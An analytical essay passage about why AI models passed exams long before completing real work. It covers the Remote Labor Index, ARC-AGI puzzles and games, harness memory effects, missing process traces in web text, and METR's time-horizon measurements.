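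This alone can produce a long lag followed by a sudden rise. As a rough illustration, suppose that a project has ten parts, that all of them have to be right, and that an agent's chance of getting each part right is *p*. Its chance of completing the project is then:

*p*^10

Raising *p* from 69% to 91.5% increases the share of projects the agent completes from 2.4% to 41%. On an exam that graded the ten parts separately, its score would rise from 69% to 91.5%, which looks like ordinary progress. Real mistakes aren't independent, and nobody has measured *p* for the Remote Labor Index. But Mazeika and colleagues did find similar hidden progress. When people compared the agents' work in pairs, they generally rated newer models above older ones, even though nearly all the work was unacceptable.

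### How long was the lag?

GPT-4 passed the bar exam in March 2023. In October 2025, the best agent could complete only one freelance project in forty, but by November 2026 the best could complete two in five. The 2023 exam results were a poor sign of how soon AI would do most computer work, since agents still failed at nearly all of these projects more than two years later. The improvement over the following year would have surprised anyone who had concluded in October 2025 that exam scores had nothing to do with such work.

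Models still score much higher on exam-style tests than on freelance work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The same model completes about 21% of the freelance projects. In 2025, some agents apparently confused eight seconds with eight minutes. A person who could solve those mathematics problems wouldn't make that mistake, though they might also be unable to animate an advertisement.

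If exam scores had risen for years with no improvement in the corresponding work, that would have been strong evidence against the general-competence view. The Remote Labor Index doesn't quite test this, because few of its projects correspond to the exams that made headlines. GDPval is a fairer test because its experts came from employers such as law firms, banks and hospitals. The lag was shorter on GDPval, where models were close to parity with the experts about two and a half years after GPT-4's exam results.

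The catch-up on freelance projects is harder to explain with the deflationary argument. The web can't have gained enough examples of jewelry design and animation in a year to account for a sixteenfold rise. Developers may have produced such examples themselves, or trained models on similar projects. In that case, the rise would show what deliberate training can do, but it would be weak evidence that the 2023 exam scores predicted performance at work.

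Exam-style scores seem to predict which models will do better work. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability, and they have about equal rates on the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on freelance projects. Fable 5.2, which did about twice as well on those projects, has since joined GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of Epoch's index. But newer models tend to be better at everything, so a few matching ranks could just reflect release dates.

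The same scores are a poor guide to whether the work is good enough to use. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for employees. An employer can usually infer something about the level of a person's work from an exam result, because other people with similar results have done the job before. Models have no such track record until somebody tests them on the work itself, and the tests so far leave out much of it. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

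## Why did abstract visual puzzles stay hard, and how were they solved?

When an agent fails at a freelance project, it can be hard to tell which of the many required skills it lacked. The ARC puzzles, which Chollet published in 2019, mostly test one ability, working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. They contain no words and require almost no knowledge, and people find them easy. Yet in 2024, when language models were passing exams in law and medicine, GPT-4o solved only about 5% of them. Models have since caught up on these puzzles, and researchers disagree about how.

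### One puzzle, worked through

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of colored grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets one more grid and has to apply the rule to it, with every cell correct. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns and use ten colors, which language models usually receive as digits. In this small invented puzzle, 0 is black, 3 is green and 6 is magenta:

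```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
0 3 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    0 0 0     3 0 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0 -> 0 0 0     6 0 0 -> 0 0 0     0 0 6 -> ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 3 0     0 0 3    6 0 3     3 0 0    ? ? ?
```

Several rules fit Example 1. Colored cells might move down two rows, they might drop to the bottom, or the whole grid might turn upside down. In Example 2, the magenta cell moves down only one row and the green cell stays where it is, so dropping to the bottom is the one rule that fits both examples.

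The test grid has two green cells in the same column, and neither example shows what happens when two cells would land in the same place. Most people would treat them as solid objects that stack up, which gives this answer:

```
0 0 0
3 0 0
3 0 6
```

The designers call this kind of background *core knowledge*. It includes the ideas that objects persist and collide, that things fall, and that a shape can have an inside and an outside.

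### From still grids to games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the test's three versions in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A puzzle from the 2019 version, ARC-AGI-1, takes people about 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but takes people about five minutes per puzzle. Solvers may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. The foundation says people can solve 100% of these puzzles, meaning that two to ten people tried each puzzle and at least two of them solved it. A typical person might not solve them all.

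ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colors, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players have to work out what the keys do and how to win, and later levels combine rules they discovered earlier. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys or flowers, and tried to make every game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. They published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. Half of the hidden games are *semi-private*, for testing commercial models over the internet, and the other half are for a contest whose entries run offline.

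### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 compares how many moves an agent needs on each level with how many people needed when they first saw it:

level score = (h / a)²

Here *a* is the agent's number of moves, and *h* is the median among the people who completed the level. If *h* is 10, an agent that takes 10 moves scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An agent that takes fewer than *h* moves gets only a little extra credit, and thinking between moves does not affect the score.

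Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. An agent that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%. If it needed twice as many moves as people on each of those levels, it would score 10%. The foundation stops commercial models at five times the human number of moves, so a model that passes only the first level, just before that limit, gets 4% of 1/15, or about 0.3%. An average score below 1% therefore means that a model rarely got past the first level of any game.

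People don't score 100% either, because they leave some levels unfinished and half of those who finish a level take at least the median number of moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### The record since 2020

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner, a search through combinations of handmade operations | About 20% |
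| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest entry with test-time training | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, NVIDIA's NVARC team | 24% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, Yi-Chia Chen | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
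| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% or 100%, depending on the harness |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Contest winner, Tufa Labs | 72.56% |

Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's statement giving o3's scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September results, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the December results.

The contest results aren't directly comparable with those of commercial models. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a contest entry has a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles. NVARC's winning entry cost ARC Prize about 20 cents per puzzle to run. In February 2026, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reached 72.9% with a system that cost $38.99 per puzzle. According to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 84.6% and 83.3%.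 Expensive systems therefore came close to the contest's 85% target well before any contest entry did. By December, four teams had passed that target within the contest budget.

### Why did models lag behind people?

According to the deflationary argument, models scored low because the web holds little text like these puzzles. Chollet made each puzzle different and kept the test puzzles private, so a model couldn't look up the answers. According to Willison's quotation, language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o four years later. Over the same period, they went from failing most professional exams to passing them. If exam scores reflected a general ability to reason, we would expect the puzzle scores to have risen by more than five points.

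But missing text can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI released GPT-4o and announced o3 in the same year, and the web didn't gain many ARC puzzles in between. OpenAI did train o3 on public ARC puzzles, but these had been available to all developers since 2019.

#### Grids as strings of digits

People see the test grid above as a picture, while a language model usually reads it as 3 0 0 0 0 6 3 0 0. In that string, each cell comes three digits after the cell above it. In a grid 30 cells wide, it comes 30 digits after, so a vertical line that a person sees at a glance becomes a series of digits spaced 30 apart.

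*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) separated reading the grids from finding the rule, and sorted the models' failures by cause. Misread grids accounted for 32 of 38 failures in one set and 25 of 32 in another. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) similarly attributes over 90% of an efficiency gain on ARC-AGI-3 to a better description of the grid, but the figure is weak evidence because it comes from a single trial.

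Reading errors probably cost models many points, but digits aren't an insurmountable obstacle. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that neither reading the grid nor the text format holds the leading models back in the games, because they can solve some games in that format when they have the right strategy. GPT-6 Astra also received the games as text and still scored 99.9%. (Everyday vision may be a different matter, since a photograph is far more complicated than a grid of ten colors.)

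#### Answering without stopping to think

In the invented puzzle, a solver can propose turning the grid upside down, check that idea against Example 2 and reject it. A model that has to write the answer immediately can't test and discard ideas first. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this is why increasing model size alone led to so little progress on ARC-AGI-1 and why reasoning models did so much better.

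The foundation's ARC-AGI-2 tests of Qwen3.8-27B, an open Chinese model, support this. The model scored 22.8% when set to reason briefly and 42.4% when set to reason at length (cited in Nguyen and Trinh, 2026, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*). Training data can't explain the difference, because the model's weights were the same.

Some systems check their ideas by writing many short programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduce the examples. A wrong program can still pass this check. In the invented puzzle, a program that moves every colored cell to the bottom row reproduces both examples, but in the test it puts two green cells in the same place and loses one of them.

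*Test-time training* also lets a system work on a puzzle before it answers. The system treats one of the examples as the test and briefly trains the model to predict that example's output from the other examples. It can make more training examples by rotating the grids or swapping colors. Rotating every grid in the invented puzzle a quarter turn makes the cells fall sideways instead of down, and the rotated outputs are still correct. This method produced the 53.5% in 2024, and NVARC used it in 2025.

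### Playing without a memory

A player of an ARC-AGI-3 game also has to remember what earlier moves revealed. OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and found that the foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One view of a game has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 views.

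OpenAI changed one setting to keep the model's reasoning and another to summarize old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the harness for a low score, but the foundation later found the same effect on hidden games. It tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while the *provider adapter* keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes long conversations.

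| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's performance with the adapter but affected it a great deal under the standard harness, although Astra did better there with no reasoning than with a little. A likely explanation is that Astra spent much of its reasoning there working out the game again after each move, as OpenAI had observed with GPT-5.6 Sol.

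The adapter gives a fairer comparison with the human testers, because people don't forget what they were thinking each time they press a key. ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that a future general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. That is a reasonable demand, but the human testers didn't face it. The standard harness also handicaps some models less than others. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with it, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with it and 97.5% with an adapter.

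Memory can't explain the lag on the first two versions, in which the solver sees the whole puzzle at once. It also doesn't fully explain the games' low scores in the spring. For *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers built harnesses around three public games and tried them on the others. In a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without one.

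Harnesses built by outsiders produced even higher scores on the public games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan new ones. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this method scored 99% without changing the models' weights. But the team reran low-scoring games on a second model and kept the better result. Scores on public games are also weak evidence, because developers can study those games in advance. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% by replaying human players' moves.

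### Did models just practice on similar puzzles?

The foundation suspects that models learned to solve the first two versions partly by practicing on many similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer could ask a model to invent puzzles in the style of the public ones and solve them. The developer could then check the solutions with a program and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. If they cover the possible rules densely enough, a hidden puzzle will closely resemble one the model has already solved.

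The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only digits and didn't mention ARC or any colors, but the model's reasoning included the phrase "Target is Green (3)" and referred to 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles conventionally use those colors for those digits, so the model must have learned the code in training.

That is convincing evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material, but not that it had practiced on millions of generated puzzles. The color code appears in public discussions of ARC, so a model could learn it from ordinary web text. A model that recognizes the format also still has to solve the puzzle.

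*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested how much the familiar format helps by replacing the digits with other symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0, and leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell substantially on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The experiment was preliminary and used public puzzles, but changing the symbols doesn't change the logic, so some of GPT-5.2's skill evidently depended on the usual digits.

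Nguyen and Trinh directly tested practice on generated puzzles. They wrote software that produced 12,000 different rules and 95,993 puzzles based on them, then used the puzzles to train NVARC's model, which has 4 billion weights. The table shows scores on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

| Extra training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.96% |
| 1,920 examples from real puzzles | 31.72% |
| The same examples plus all 95,993 generated puzzles | 28.61% |

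None of the models trained on generated puzzles did better than the one trained only on real examples. Scores varied by about two points between identical runs, so the generated puzzles may not have done any harm.

This suggests that not just any large set of generated puzzles will help, but it doesn't show that practice is useless, because the generated puzzles differed from real ones in obvious ways. The output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10% of the generated pairs, compared with 70% in the public test puzzles. NVARC's model had also already trained on millions of artificial examples. Nguyen and Trinh raised the score of the larger Qwen3.8-27B from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by changing how the model worked on a puzzle, for example by checking its answers with a program.

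### Learning a game nobody had published

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to make practice on similar puzzles less useful. Its designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, with little overlap in their rules. ARC Prize (2026) says models can't memorize the hidden games because they aren't public. If GPT-6 Astra had only memorized the public games, it should have done badly on the hidden ones.

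Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that the number of moves would keep separating people from AI, because it assumed that even a successful model would need much more trial and error. The result matters because Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently one acquires skills, and this test measures how much experience of a game the player needs.

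Astra's notes show part of how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where the objects were and which moves to make next. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of colored mechanisms. In another harness, where it could run code, Astra wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict how the patrols would move.

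The comparison with people makes Astra look somewhat better than it is. Thinking doesn't count as a move, so a model can think for a long time before each one. The human testers played about nine games in a 90-minute session, and they got a bonus for finishing a game but apparently none for using fewer moves. Astra's best run also cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 for a person.

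Outsiders also can't rule out that a model was trained on similar games. The 25 public games had been available for more than five months, and a developer could have generated thousands more like them. The foundation warns against this kind of training, which it calls *domain-specific overfitting*. Such training couldn't teach a model the rules of a hidden game, but it could teach a good way to explore one: try each key, see what changes, form a theory and test it in a few moves.

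The contest entries show more clearly how a system handles a new game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that runs without internet access. For each game, the agent tries short series of moves to test its ideas about the rules, then records the confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files it can read later. With no training on the test games, the system scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard and 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's. Frieder concludes that no single component explains these scores. One submission in each contest also used weights improved by reinforcement learning, so practice played some part.

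Practice and adaptation therefore both seem to have contributed. Practice on generated puzzles plausibly explains some of the progress on the static grids, where hidden and public puzzles are similar. It explains progress on the games much less well, because a player who has learned to explore still has to discover each game's rules.

### Did anyone need the web?

Some systems that solve ARC puzzles were trained without any text. The Tiny Recursive Model, whose paper won an award in 2025, has about 7 million weights and was trained only on puzzles. It repeatedly revises its answer before giving a final one. ARC Prize puts its scores at about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. A later variant, described in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), reached 50.0% and 8.3%. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half.

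These networks did much better on ARC-AGI-1 than GPT-4o, which was trained on a large part of the web and solved 5% of the puzzles. Training on web text was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for solving many of the easier puzzles.

The networks get a kind of practice that GPT-4o didn't. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that researchers train them on the examples from the test puzzles as well as on the public puzzles, and expand each puzzle into 1,000 versions by turning, flipping and recoloring the grids. This is fair, because every solver gets to see the examples and the test answers stay hidden. But the extra versions in effect teach the network that a rotated or recolored puzzle is still the same kind of puzzle, which a person already knows. Vakde also says that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles occurs in the training puzzles. For these networks,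 the puzzles are close to in distribution, even though the training set contains no text.

A system called CompressARC trains a new network on each puzzle alone and looks for the shortest description that accounts for the examples. ARC Prize reports that it scored roughly 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short rules with the help of handmade pattern detectors, and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles. The knowledge in these systems comes from their designers rather than from training text.

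On the harder puzzles, systems that start from a language model score much higher than those that don't. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 2026, less than half of Frieder's 87.22%. One possible reason is that the web contains a lot of computer code. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that a model trained on vast amounts of Python has also learned common ways of manipulating grids, so training on text helps it solve visual puzzles. If so, models learned many of the techniques needed for ARC puzzles from the web, even though the puzzles themselves weren't there, but couldn't combine those techniques until they could reason before answering.

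This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of web text, because Frieder's model has more than a thousand times as many weights as the network trained from scratch. Frieder's model can also write and run programs, while the smaller networks have to produce the finished grid directly. To measure what the text contributed, researchers would have to train a network as large as Frieder's on puzzles alone and give it an equally good way to check its answers.

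## Does the web show how long work is done, or only the result?

A player in an ARC-AGI-3 game has to try something, notice that it failed and change plans. Long projects require this over weeks or months, but most text on the web doesn't show people doing it. People publish papers, programs and reports once they are finished. They rarely write down the dead ends and changes of plan along the way, and when they do, the notes usually stay private. A *process trace* is a record of how somebody did a piece of work, including the false starts and corrections.

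Models passed exams years before they could finish most freelance projects. This could be because the web is full of finished answers, which are what exams require, but has few records of someone working through a long project. If so, exams are in distribution and long projects aren't, even if both consist entirely of text.

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), a paper on training methods, starts from the premise that the reasoning behind a text is "usually not explicitly presented in our pretraining data." *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025), another paper on training methods, starts from the same premise. It says that a mathematical proof has a logical flow, but behind it lie "many decisions involving trial and error, hypothesis verification, and consideration of counterexamples." The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have discussed a related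 difficulty. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), a blogger's summary of their conversation, long tasks remain hard for reinforcement learning because the model has to get a whole sequence of steps right.

### What a finished proof leaves out

Suppose a student has to prove that *x*² stays close to 4 when *x* stays close to 2. For any tolerance *t*, the student must say how close *x* has to be to 2 for *x*² to be within *t* of 4. A textbook might give this proof:

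> If *x* is within both 1 and *t*/5 of 2, then *x* + 2 is positive and less than 5. Since *x*² − 4 = (*x* − 2)(*x* + 2), *x*² differs from 4 by less than *t*/5 × 5 = *t*.

The student's notes might look more like this:

1. *x*² − 4 = (*x* − 2)(*x* + 2), and *x* + 2 is about 4, so try keeping *x* within *t*/4.
2. Check with *t* = 1. Then *x* = 2.24 is close enough, but 2.24² = 5.0176, which is more than 1 away from 4. So *t*/4 fails.
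3. The trouble is that *x* + 2 can be slightly more than 4. If *x* stays within 1 of 2, then *x* + 2 stays below 5, so use *t*/5.

A model training on the textbook version has to predict the 5 in the first sentence before anything on the page explains it. The student found the 5 by making a mistake, testing it and going back, but the proof shows only the result. The model can predict the 5 by recalling similar proofs or by doing the calculation internally. Doing the work internally is feasible for a calculation this short, but not for an idea that took its author a month.

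The notes are easier to predict, because each line follows from the ones above it. They also show what to do when a plan turns out to be wrong, which a model can't learn from the finished proof.

### One slip in a hundred steps

A model that seldom notices its own mistakes can still do well on short questions. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making an error it never recovers from. Its chance of completing 100 steps is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. If *e* is the chance of an error at each step and *c* is the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs, its chance of completing *n* steps is:

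(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*

This table keeps the chance of an error at 1% per step and changes only the share that the agent catches.

| Errors caught | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that catches none of its errors does almost as well on a ten-step exam question as one that catches nearly all of them, but it almost never completes a 1,000-step project that the other agent nearly always completes. So if models learned little about correcting errors from the web, we would expect this to hurt their performance most on long tasks.

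The same arithmetic also means that agents can improve quickly. An agent that learns to catch nine out of ten of its errors can do tasks about ten times as long as before, even if it makes errors just as often.

### Where process does get written down

The web does show some of how work gets done. Version histories record successive changes to a program. In a bug thread, one person may propose a fix, another may report that it broke something else, and a third may find the real cause. SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from records like these. People correct each other in forum arguments, and lecture transcripts sometimes show a lecturer making a mistake at the blackboard and fixing it. In the Polymath projects, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers began in 2009, mathematicians worked on open problems in public blog comments and left the failed ideas in place.

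These records get less detailed as the work gets longer. A version history shows what changed but often not why, and many programmers tidy it before publishing, merging several failed attempts into one successful change. Forum users mostly ask about problems they can describe in a few paragraphs. When a team drops an approach after six weeks, it usually does so in a meeting or a private chat.

No one seems to have published a count of the process traces in any training corpus, so both sides are relying on impressions. But even if only one token in a thousand of Olmo 3's pretraining data came from process traces, the model would have read about two human lifetimes' worth of them. Ruis and colleagues found that models learn procedures from documents that demonstrate them, so scattered examples of "that didn't work, because..." might be enough to teach a general habit of backtracking. They are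 less likely to teach a model when to abandon a plan that has already taken a month.

### Can a model reconstruct the missing thoughts?

If authors leave out their reasoning, a model could try to fill it in. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* proposes a way to do this during pretraining. Call the published text *X* and the missing thoughts *Z*. Ordinary pretraining fits p(*X*), the probability of the text alone. The proposed method trains a model on two things:

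- q(*Z* | *X*), which means inferring the thoughts from the text
- p(*Z*, *X*), which means predicting the thoughts and the text together

For the proof above, *X* is the textbook version and *Z* could be the student's notes. The model reads the beginning of a document and its continuation, then writes the reasoning that leads from one to the other. Training on the expanded text should teach it more than training on the bare proof, because the expanded text shows where the 5 comes from. The team also expects a model trained this way to get better at inferring thoughts, and so to produce better training material for another round.

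*Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* tested a similar idea on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The researchers had a language model write down what an expert might have been thinking while writing a text, such as recalling a fact, making a decision or checking a step. They then trained Gemma further on scientific or legal texts, with and without these thoughts, and compared the results. With the thoughts added to legal texts, scores rose by 4.3 points on MMLU's science and mathematics questions.

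Legal texts contain hardly any chemistry, so some habit of reasoning seems to have carried over between fields, as the general-competence view predicts. But part of the gain may have come from the skill of the model that wrote the thoughts. MMLU consists of short exam questions, so the result doesn't show that reconstructed thoughts help with long work.

Reconstructed thoughts may not help much, since the model that writes them already has the end of the text. If it has to explain how the student arrived at *t*/5, it will probably produce a direct route, because the proof doesn't show the failed attempt with *t*/4. The reconstruction could then supply the missing reasoning but leave out the mistakes and recoveries, which matter most for long tasks.

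### How long are the tasks that models complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of progress on long work. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and explains the details in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays experienced professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

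chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *b* determines how steeply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's *time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. A thousand one-hour math problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This is close to the kind of work that finished texts leave out.

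From 2019 to early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes that August. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

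This is hard to reconcile with the idea that missing process traces put a lasting limit on models. The web can't have gained many records of week-long work between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, and adapting to mistakes is the skill that finished texts supposedly fail to teach. Models must have learned much of it in some other way, most likely by practicing in post-training, where their own attempts supply the process traces.

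#### How far to trust the horizons

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed an earlier version of the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

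Human times are especially uncertain for long tasks. In the version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the other 26 had only estimates. By May, METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, partly to address this.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with length. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. One possible reason is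 that a model can write most half-hour programs in one go, while longer tasks force it to test and revise. That would fit the explanation that models struggle with long tasks because web text leaves out the process, but Fithian's result doesn't establish the cause.

METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes long work difficult. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can usually check the result. The people METR times lack the background knowledge an employee builds up over years, as new hires or freelancers do. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

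The November update therefore included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to assess. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing them, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true only if a design can pass METR's bar without being useful. Either way, models are improving at this work too, but from a much lower level.

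Missing records of the process could explain the lag, since published tests of AI don't show the discarded versions. But developers also can't easily check answers to these tasks automatically, which makes it harder to train a model on them. The two explanations are hard to separate because work that people judge by taste is often work whose process nobody records.

### Do agents slip, or can't they do the task?

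In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failures caused mainly by random slips would produce a mix of successes and failures on the same task. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six attempts at a task would have gone the same way only about 3% of the time, rather than about two-thirds of the time.

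So the particular task mattered much more than luck. GPT-5 evidently lacked something that certain tasks required, and a second or third attempt didn't help. It could be a way of working that the web doesn't show, but it could equally be knowledge of some tool or a correct reading of an instruction.

OpenAI's figures for its own research point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If errors accumulated at a constant rate, they would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. But ratios in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) imply that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for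 Google. The agents therefore seem to fail at many short tasks for reasons mostly unrelated to length.

Naam compares those 12 minutes with the 26.7 hours projected from benchmark scores and concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do at work. The gap is real, but using an 80% level exaggerates it. Employees sometimes ask for the impossible or forget an essential fact. If a fifth of requests failed for such reasons, no agent could reliably reach 80% even on the shortest tasks. The 46% figure for tasks of several hours better reflects how useful the agents are.

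The breakdown by type of task doesn't fit the missing-process explanation well. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for *inference*, the running of trained models. Hardly anyone publishes records of monitoring training runs at a large AI company, whereas the web is full of finished code. If the shortage of process traces were the main obstacle, we might expect the agents to do better at the coding than at the checks. Still, checking a run may be easier than writing complex code, and OpenAI has private records of its training runs that it could have trained its models on.

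### Three days in business

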